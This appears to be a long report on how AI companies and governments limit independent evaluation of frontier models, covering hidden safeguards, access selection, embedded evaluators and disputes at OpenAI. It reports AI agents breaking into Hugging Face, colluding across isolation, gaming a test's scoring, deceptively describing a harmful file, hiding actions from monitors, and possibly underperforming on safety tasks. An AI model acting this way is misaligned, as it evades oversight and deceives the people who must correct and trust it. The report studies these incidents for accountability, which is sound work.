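Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of programming tasks at full strength but only 50% when the company weakens it, and a safeguard affects one task in five. If the safeguard is visible, the researcher can report an 80% success rate on the unaffected tasks and explain that a fifth are missing. Those results could still mislead if the missing tasks were unusually hard, but readers would know to ask about them. If the safeguard is hidden, the researcher measures 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74% and reports that as the model's ability. Running more tasks doesn't correct the error, because the average will settle at 74%.

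The safeguard can also distort comparisons. If it affects requests about AI more often than requests about websites, a study may conclude that the model is worse at programming AI systems. To check, a researcher would need to run the same tasks on a version without the safeguard, which outsiders don't have. Even then, they would need about 770 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 74% from one of 80%.

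A company could also use a hidden downgrade against one person, who might never find out. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this. Its safeguard targeted a type of request, and critics learned of it because Anthropic disclosed it in its own system card.

A model could also underperform without its maker intending it. For example, a model might complete 16% of a set of coding tasks when a researcher presents them as work on making models more capable, but only 10% when the researcher presents the same tasks as safety research. An outsider who measured that gap couldn't tell whether it came from the model's training or from a safeguard the company had added.

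### Governments

Sometimes the government, rather than the company, decides who gets access. In June 2026, days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic took both offline to comply with a directive from President Trump that blocked foreign nationals from using them. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the administration, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI hadn't named any of the roughly 20 customers, so outsiders couldn't check whether they included an independent researcher.

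The government's stated concern was cybersecurity, and even David Sacks, a Trump adviser who accused Anthropic of alarming officials, saw some truth in the company's warnings about Mythos. But Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risks that other public models didn't already pose. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were choosing companies one by one, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

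Officials may also have wanted to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk after it raised concerns about AI in war, and Anthropic was fighting the administration in court. But OpenAI, which had better relations with the administration, also had to restrict its release, so punishment is less likely to be the whole explanation.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost some of its early access in September. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first, although it had given access to similar US bodies. The institute had never missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told Parliament that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico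 report that the White House later asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share the models they released on 22 September until US authorities had tested them. Neither company answered ITPro's request for confirmation.

The institute's nationality explains these exclusions better than anything it had found or said. If no foreign organisation could test Mythos 5.1, the institute was treated like every other organisation outside the US, and it did get to test GPT-6 Astra before release. Still, a government can now prevent an independent body from testing a model early even if the company is willing, and the public may not learn whether the government or the company made the decision.

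### Telling policy from retaliation

Outsiders can compare a company's behaviour with what they would expect from an ordinary policy. The table lists five ways to do so. All five depend on the researcher knowing that the company has restricted their access, so they don't work if the company hides the downgrade.

| Test | Evidence of ordinary policy | Evidence of retaliation | Can outsiders apply it now? |
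| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published rules | A clear rule already covered the conduct | The rule is vague, or the company changed it after the criticism | Yes for public terms; no for private contracts and secret thresholds |
| Equal treatment | Uncritical users who did the same thing also lost access | Only the critic lost access | Partly, by comparing experiences or running an experiment |
| Reasons given | The company gives a specific reason that fits the facts | It gives no reason, or its reasons change | Only if the company gives one |
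| Timing | The restriction came before the criticism | It came soon after the criticism | Yes, if the researcher kept dated records |
| Appeal results | Critics win appeals as often as other users | Critics lose more often for similar conduct | No, because companies don't report results for critics separately |

The easiest way to test a company's motive is to check whether the researcher broke a published rule. But red teaming breaks so many of these rules that the test helps mainly when the rule is new or when no rule covers what the researcher did.

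The timing of a suspension is easy to overrate as evidence of retaliation, and it is much weaker evidence when the researcher criticizes the company often. If an automatic filter suspends a researcher on a random day, the suspension has roughly a one-in-four chance of falling within a week after a critical post if the researcher publishes one every month, and about a 2% chance if they publish one a year.

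An experiment could test whether a company treats critics and other researchers equally. For example, 20 known critics and 20 researchers with no history of criticism could send identical prompts from similar accounts. If the company suspended five of the 40 accounts, the probability that all five would belong to critics by chance is about 2.4%. The participants would risk their accounts, though, and the critics would have to use their real names, so differences in their past use could affect the result. A company might also retaliate only after an especially damaging paper, which the experiment wouldn't reproduce.

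Companies explain their decisions to some customers in more detail than to others. OpenAI published a detailed explanation when it planned to cut off a tool owned by SpaceX, but its support staff couldn't tell individual Daybreak users which check they had failed. Keeping the details of a security check secret makes the check harder to cheat, but OpenAI could still tell people whether the problem was their identity, their country or their past conduct.

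Appeals could provide the best evidence of motive if companies published the outcomes of researchers' appeals separately and named the kind of rule involved in each case. Anthropic publishes only totals for all its users, and OpenAI's Daybreak verification had no appeals in August.

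## How does dependence on a company's permission change what researchers study and publish?

A company can affect what researchers publish about its models without suspending anyone's access. It can choose which applicants get access, and researchers who want to keep theirs may pick safer topics or hold back results. Other researchers may never apply. Together, the published papers can then mislead people even if each one is accurate.

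### A worked example

Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 research groups want to study a model, and 50 of them would report a serious flaw if they got access. The provider admits 40% of these 50 groups and 80% of the others, perhaps because the others' proposals fit its priorities better. Of the 60 groups it admits, 20 report a flaw, so 33% of the resulting papers report one, compared with 50% if every group had been given access.

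Suppose also that five of those 20 groups, worried about their accounts, leave the flaw out of their papers. The share of papers that report a flaw falls to 25%, or to 27% (15 of 55) if those five groups publish nothing. The last row of the table adds ten groups that would have found a flaw but never apply because they expect a rejection.

| What happens | Groups that report a flaw | Groups that report none | Share reporting a flaw |
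| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone gets access and publishes | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| The provider admits 40% of flaw-finding groups and 80% of others | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| A quarter of the admitted flaw-finding groups also leave out the flaw | 15 | 45 | 25% |
| Ten flaw-finding groups also never apply | 12 | 44 | 21% |

The error from admissions depends on the ratio between the acceptance rates for flaw-finding groups and for other groups, not on how many groups get in. If half the applicants would find flaws, a provider that admitted 4% of those and 8% of the rest would also end up with flaw-finders as only 33% of its admitted groups. So OpenAI and Anthropic could publish their overall acceptance rates without revealing this bias. It would be more informative to find rejected applicants who studied the model anyway, at their own expense, and compare how often they and the admitted groups reported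 flaws.

The bias matters less if all 50 groups would have found the same flaw, because one paper describing it settles the question. It matters more if each group would have found a different flaw, or if a regulator asks what most studies conclude.

A company can influence research without intending to. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which an industry supports researchers whose methods already suit it, without interfering in their work. Its example is pharmaceutical companies that funded heart researchers whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. The researchers may have been sincere, but the funding helped them become prominent in their field.

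### What AI researchers say they avoid

The most direct evidence about AI comes from Longpre and colleagues, who summarised informal discussions among themselves and other AI model evaluators. Researchers worried about having their accounts suspended, partly because they needed the same accounts for other work. Many waited to see what happened to whoever went first, then did only what that person had done. Researchers also had an incentive to choose milder subjects, such as a fairly harmless prompt attack instead of a dangerous one, or text instead of offensive images.

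Researchers with results were unsure whether to publish the findings, the methods or the prompts. Some might share their work only with close contacts, which makes it harder for anyone else to check. Others published late, and Longpre and colleagues thought delays were a particular problem for the most sensitive findings. Researchers also differed on whether to warn a company before publishing.

Longpre and colleagues call their sample imperfect because it consists of people who had chosen to do safety research. It excludes anyone who decided against it, couldn't get access or feared a lawsuit, so it is a poor guide to how many people stay away. The sample may also be biased in the other direction, since people campaigning for protection may remember bad experiences best. Longpre and colleagues gave no counts, so we can't tell how many projects researchers dropped or changed.

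There seems to be no survey from 2025 or 2026 that counts them either. The closest recent work, *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026), compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. OpenAI required its own approval for national security or intelligence uses, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct way to ask for it. OpenAI also banned classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, which many computational social scientists do as part of their work. Anthropic banned systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical and safety reasons. Three of the companies had rules about impersonating humans, which could cause problems for psychologists who compare chatbots with people.

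Most of these rules affect researchers who use a model as a tool, whether they admire the company or criticize it. The rules against breaking through a model's safeguards are more relevant to criticism, and Davidson and colleagues argue that they would prohibit important research on how easily people can get past those safeguards. Davidson's team studied the documents and left interviews with affected researchers for later, so their findings are good evidence of what a careful researcher might avoid, but not of what researchers have avoided.

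Dependence on free credits also affects whether researchers can repeat their work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa from 2022 to 2025, all of which ran on time-limited resources. IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages, relied on five short-term sources of computing, each requiring a separate application. A group with only temporary resources can't promise to test next year's models.

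Adan and colleagues rated how free each project's African researchers were to choose what to test, publish the results and keep testing new models without risking their access. Only two projects got a high rating, and both controlled their resources as well as the design of their studies. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation grant, and a South African team used its universities' own hardware and some rented computing. Researchers who designed a study but ran it on resources that someone else controlled never got more than a "partial" rating.

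This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because Adan and colleagues' definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests, which they acknowledge builds in some of the result. They also studied only twelve projects, and they measured who held control, not whether a provider had used it to change a finding. The South African project shows that independent work can be fairly cheap, although its reliance on volunteers limited its size.

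### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

Better evidence comes from social media, where researchers have depended on companies for longer. New York University's Ad Observatory studied political advertising through a browser extension that Facebook users installed to send copies of the ads they saw to a public database. On 3 August 2021, Facebook announced that it had disabled the researchers' accounts, apps, pages and access to the platform, according to Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform*. Facebook said the extension evaded its detection systems and scraped data such as usernames and links to profiles.

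Facebook had some grounds to worry about privacy. Common Dreams (2021) cites a CNET report that the extension collected non-public information, including why a user had seen an ad. Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, wrote that "research is not an excuse to break privacy rules" and recalled the $5 billion fine the company had paid after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a developer gathered data in the name of research. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* replied that the users whose data the project had taken without consent were advertisers, and their ads were already public.

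Facebook also cited its privacy order with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as a reason for the decision. NYU Tandon's *FTC rejects Facebook’s justification for cutting off researchers as ‘inaccurate’* describes a letter in which Samuel Levine, who was then running the commission's consumer protection bureau, corrected this. The letter weakens Facebook's claim that it had no choice, but it doesn't settle whether the extension broke Facebook's own terms, which Facebook could enforce or waive as it liked.

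Laura Edelson, who led the work, said the decision also cut off the researchers' access to the data in Facebook's own Ad Library. Edelson and McCoy (2021), in *Facebook is obstructing our work on disinformation. Other researchers could be next*, wrote that they had to suspend investigations into Facebook's role in vaccine misinformation, distrust of elections and the attack on the US Capitol. AI researchers described the same situation to Longpre and colleagues, in which a company's objection to one experiment can end all of a researcher's work on its product.

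### X's prices and its lawsuit

The best figures on abandoned research come from X. In February 2023, the company, then called Twitter, told academics it would end their free access to an API that had given them about 10 million tweets a month. It replaced this with paid plans costing $100 to $42,000 a month, and the cheaper ones supplied less data than the free access had.

That September, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers at the request of Reuters, and Dang reported the results there. The researchers had cancelled 30 projects and moved 27 to other platforms, while 47 had stalled and 47 were continuing. Most respondents who had cancelled or paused a study blamed the API changes. A former employee told Reuters that the company had ended free access because it urgently needed to raise revenue and cut costs.

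The price rise was therefore probably not aimed at critics. Josephine Lukito, who helped run the survey, said in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) that it also stopped people from studying expressions of joy on the platform. But it still prevented a lot of potential criticism. Some work on disinformation stalled or was cancelled while European regulators were investigating how X handled disinformation.

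In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published reports accusing X of failing to moderate harmful content and profiting from it. X accused the group of improperly accessing its data and making false claims. In the survey two months later, 104 of 167 respondents (62%) were concerned about possible legal action over their data or findings. One researcher studying how people discuss rape had moved the study from X to another platform because of the legal risk and doubts about the quality of data collected without the API.

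These figures are probably too high for researchers in general. The coalition sent the survey to its own members and academic mailing lists, and people whose projects had suffered were more likely to answer. Worrying about a lawsuit is also different from giving up a project, and nobody can separate the effect of the lawsuit from the effect of the price. The survey is still good evidence that a lawsuit against one organisation can worry many people whom the company hasn't threatened.

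Having to get a company's permission can put researchers off even when access is free. Lukito said that TikTok required researchers to run their projects past the company to use its research API, which made many of them hesitant.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, took a more cooperative approach to the 2020 US presidential election, working with outside academics on a series of studies of Facebook and Instagram. It paid for the research, but the academics themselves took no money from the company. They chose the methods, had the final say on how to interpret the results and hired their own public relations team.

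Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed Meta's project with outside academics for three years, attending more than 500 hours of meetings and conducting 41 interviews. Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Wagner thought the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and didn't consider the project a model for others.

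In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner said that the academics never had the raw data on individual users. Meta could refuse their requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it would not let them design new Facebook features and test whether these reduced polarisation. Wagner said one could argue that Meta had vetted the academics in advance, because they all came from an earlier data-sharing programme, Social Science One. However, some were long-standing critics of the company, which is evidence against the idea that Meta admitted only sympathetic researchers.

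In one case, Meta refused to give academics data on who follows whom, which they considered essential for understanding a social network. After the journal *Science* had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the academics could have used a different kind of network data, which another team on the project had. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

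Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments on users' feeds first, and told Wagner that these were the least likely to find large effects. There was an innocent reason for this, since these experiments were quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal, and the academics agreed. But when the first four of about 17 papers appeared in July 2023, nearly three years after the election, many headlines suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarisation.

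Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, then claimed that the papers added to research showing little evidence that the platforms' key features cause harmful polarisation by themselves. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal. Meta had wanted to publish Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but held it back when the lead academics protested.

Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's team later reported that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which reduced the amount of it on the platform during the study. The published paper didn't mention the measures, so the journal's reviewers couldn't take them into account. Heiss and Freiling (2026) note in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* that the study's academic researchers have acknowledged that the measures could have affected the results. Meta had good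 reasons to reduce harmful content around an election, but outside researchers who depended on the company for their data couldn't check what else it was changing.

### Industry ties and research findings

In other fields, researchers have measured the link between industry funding and findings. Heiss and Freiling cite a review of studies on whether sugary drinks contribute to excess weight and type 2 diabetes. Most industry-sponsored studies found no effect, while nearly all independent ones found an association. This comparison can't show whether the industry chose sympathetic researchers or researchers adjusted their work to please the industry, but either would mislead someone who judged the evidence by counting papers.

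*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 social media papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but readers could find a link to industry in only 20% of the papers. The definition of a tie was broad. It included having worked with a company's employees in the previous three to five years, and a link to Microsoft counted even if the paper was about X.

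Company ties were unusually common in papers on why people share misinformation and rare in papers on how the platforms themselves work. Companies may have preferred to support research on users instead of products, or they may have picked researchers who were already studying users. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. It also didn't test whether authors with ties reach conclusions more favorable to the companies than authors without ties who study the same question.

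The ties were concentrated in a small group. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the years of industry support, and authors with six or more of these papers almost always had a tie. Of the academics who edited the papers, 34% had one. Researchers a company favours early in their careers may therefore later help decide whose work gets published, although companies may also seek out people who are already successful.

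### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI providers control what outsiders can see even more than social networks do, because researchers can see public posts but not other people's chatbot conversations. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) notes that companies in both industries have created barriers to outside research.

Unlike social media researchers, AI researchers can generate their own data by sending prompts, so they don't need information about other people. Privacy, Facebook's main defence, is therefore a poor reason to restrict this kind of research, though a good reason to protect users' conversations. Heiss and Freiling contrast social media with the food and drug industries, where academics can often produce their own data. AI falls between the two, because anyone can test a model but only the provider knows how people use it.

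Studying AI models can also be cheaper than studying X. Nearly every researcher who spoke to Reuters said they couldn't afford X's new prices, whereas $1,000 is enough for a useful study of a model's short answers. Researchers whom OpenAI or Anthropic turns down for free credits can often pay instead, so the distortion in the worked example is smaller in practice, at least for cheap experiments. Researchers can also download open-weight models, which they can't do with a platform like Facebook. But results from Llama may not apply to ChatGPT, just as researchers who moved from X to Reddit couldn't find out what was happening on X.

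AI companies can also justify restrictions by citing the risk of misuse, which social networks mostly couldn't do. The same risk makes outside testing more valuable. Stanford HAI points out that the companies' policies don't allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security.

The closest match to Meta's election project is the Economic Research Exchange, OpenAI's data-sharing scheme for economists. The economists may be more independent in that they work with the data themselves, whereas Meta's staff handled the raw data in the election studies. But they are less independent in other ways, because they accept the company's money, which the academics who worked with Meta refused to do, and have to coordinate publication with it. Wagner's criteria for independent research include a say in which papers come first, which OpenAI's published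 terms don't cover.

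## Are evaluators invited inside the companies more independent?

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a provider, with access to some of its internal systems and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both began hosting embedded evaluators in 2026. These evaluators have learned things about the companies' models that no paying customer could, but most have had less freedom than a customer to choose their questions and publish the answers. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives evaluators much more freedom than OpenAI's agreements do.

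### What an ordinary invitation allows

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 followed the usual arrangement. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and used the model through an API (METR, 2026). OpenAI supplied the final version and a "railfree" one, let METR read the model's raw reasoning, and updated its answers to a questionnaire about risks. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post, which METR disclosed at the top.

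METR had got better terms earlier in the year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) begins by stating that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't see what a company has cut from a report, so such a statement helps them judge how far to trust what remains. Evaluators have since negotiated over the right to make such statements.

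### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the conditions of the investigation as well as its findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, joined them under contract.

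OpenAI set the period the evaluators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and they had seven questions to answer. They could not investigate earlier incidents during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how OpenAI had handled its own inquiry. They also couldn't run experiments on the model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI told them it had withdrawn the model from its own researchers too.

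The investigators spent two days at OpenAI at the end of July and went back twice in August, for six days in all. Even the lowest access level that Charnock and colleagues proposed allows at least 20 business days. OpenAI gave the team about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including their raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. Each investigator would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day to finish them all in six days, so the team left most of the analysis to AI agents.

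Greenblatt wrote afterwards that those agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong noticed that the team had relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack. In one case an analysis agent did not make clear that another agent had acted maliciously and deceptively when it sent Hugging Face a harmful file with an innocent description. The investigators had no specific evidence that the analysis agent did this on purpose.

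METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free API credits and used about $400,000 of them. That is 400 times the standard grant for outside researchers, and without the credits three people could not have searched so much material.

The access let the investigators discover things that an outsider with an API account could not have. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. From the agents' reasoning, the investigators concluded that their main goal was to learn how OpenAI's test was scored. The agents feared that an automated check would disqualify answers they had obtained by cheating, but the investigators understood that OpenAI had never switched on such a check. On the last visit, the team also learned that "PHASEONE", a name that appeared throughout the messages, usually referred to an agent that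 had organised much of the work. The team had previously taken it for a stage of a project.

The investigators had less control over the published version. OpenAI could redact any non-public information and allowed only 30 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private report. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after comments from OpenAI. They kept the right to describe the terms of the investigation and to tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything else important, and they reported that it had not.

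Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that their relationship with OpenAI influenced the report. METR depends on good working relations with AI companies, and the investigators didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders after an incident. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although the investigators stand by their main conclusions. Most evidence of researchers holding back to protect their access is second-hand, but this account comes from the researchers themselves. They do not specify which passages would have been different.

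One reader on LessWrong argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI had editorial control and METR's future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Others replied that the report was far better than OpenAI's account alone. The period that the team was permitted to examine began on 26 June, though almost all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. One commenter overstated the limit, complaining that the team could examine only 7 to 13 July, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the same dates.

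After the investigators pointed out in a draft that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back for the last visit and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. Evaluators who can report gaps in their evidence therefore have some leverage, because a company that wants a convincing report has a reason to fill those gaps.

### The monitoring pilot

Over the same weeks, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI in a separate exercise to test the system it uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could study internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They worked on company devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

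They found several new flaws, including one that could have let agents hide many actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but they did not verify the fixes. Such flaws would have been hard to find without access to the code, and the exercise probably made OpenAI's users safer.

The public learned much less than OpenAI did. The company received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions on their own initiative. UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*, citing CNBC, reports that the evaluators said the pilot was never meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public.

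Keeping the flaws themselves secret is easy to defend, since describing an unrepaired flaw helps anyone who wants to exploit it. A ban on mentioning redactions is harder to defend, because a note that something is missing reveals almost nothing. OpenAI had accepted such notes in the Hugging Face investigation, with the same two organisations and at about the same time, so it did not have to refuse them here for security reasons. METR and Redwood expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

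### The September pledges and Anthropic's agreement with METR

In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI laboratories. On 12 September Altman responded by promising independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI.

The details were harder to agree on. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

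Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' internal design. Anthropic has given up the right to veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in a few defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

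Anthropic wants its evaluators to be financially independent, for example by owning no shares in the company and taking no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

METR is the only evaluator with these rights. Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow studies and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review, so SecureBio has a reason to keep Anthropic happy while reviewing its work, even if nobody at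 Anthropic intends that.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, welcomed the METR agreement but said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the inspectors that regulators station in large banks. Krell pointed out that banks get rotating teams and that their procedures have been examined for decades. He expected six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The Hugging Face team's trouble with 1,300 transcripts supports his concern, although METR's staff at Anthropic can choose what to examine and ask follow-up questions.

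The exclusion of model architecture could matter more than the number of people. Some architectures let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would make the model harder for anyone to monitor. An evaluator who can't see the architecture may notice that a model's written reasoning has become less informative but not learn why. Anthropic has a serious reason for the exclusion, since architecture is among its most valuable secrets and METR also works with its competitors.

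### The three firings at OpenAI

In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, partly because of a disagreement over the same kind of secret. The most detailed account is the Wall Street Journal's, in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the story "confused", and the company began looking for the source.

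OpenAI's investigators called in the three researchers, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had chatted with an outside safety researcher through disappearing messages on the app Signal. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three.

Korbak and Balesni both had reasons to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, and he says he contacted Greenblatt on Signal and on OpenAI's internal Slack. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

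OpenAI maintains that the three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. It had not approved the use of Signal, but says that wasn't the only reason for the firings. The three deny leaking anything and say they never got a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Wang was told the reason was repeated access to an executive's email. Wang describes having asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opening a sensitive message by mistake and reporting it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

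The three had been critical of OpenAI before it fired them. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026) reports that they had accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (thezvi), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Korbak was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say it.

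The evidence doesn't establish why OpenAI fired the three employees. A company looking for a leak would be alarmed by disappearing messages to the suspected leaker, whatever the employees' opinions. But OpenAI has not publicly identified the information they supposedly mishandled, and all three had argued for outside scrutiny. Mowshowitz accepts that the company may have legal and ethical reasons to keep quiet.

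The effect on evaluators is easier to predict, because they depend on employees to tell them where to look. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He has a stake in the dispute, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI was right to fire him, since staff can't tell exactly what he did wrong. In a letter to OpenAI's board, the three asked the company to keep its promise about embedded auditors and to explain how employees may work with outside safety groups. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company strongly agreed with their recommendations.

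### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four study AI models, and Goodfire specialises in the models' internal workings. OpenAI promised "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under a White House accord on AI safety.

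The table draws on ITPro, Mother Jones and Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, which quotes the announcements at length. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

| Assessor | Subject | Length | Staff it can talk to | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Employees OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain the effect |
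| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, still under discussion | None reported | Employees OpenAI has approved | Findings; detailed redaction terms not reported |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Nothing public about models used only inside OpenAI |
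| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by examining models' internals | None reported | OpenAI's researchers, whom it works alongside | Mainly for OpenAI's staff, with some findings made public |

Apollo's assessment involves six people working for four months, or roughly 500 working days, compared with 18 for the three people who carried out the Hugging Face investigation in the summer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

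METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. METR had also asked to study incidents inside the company. Transluce said at the outset that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

Goodfire's work looks the least like an independent assessment, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It may be valuable, because a team that finds a fault during training can help OpenAI fix it, but the public shouldn't count it as an audit.

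OpenAI decides which employees the assessors can interview, and in many cases it also approves each member of their teams, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. METR has since hired Greenblatt, who knows the Hugging Face transcripts best. If OpenAI also approves METR's team members, it could exclude Greenblatt, though nobody has reported that it did.

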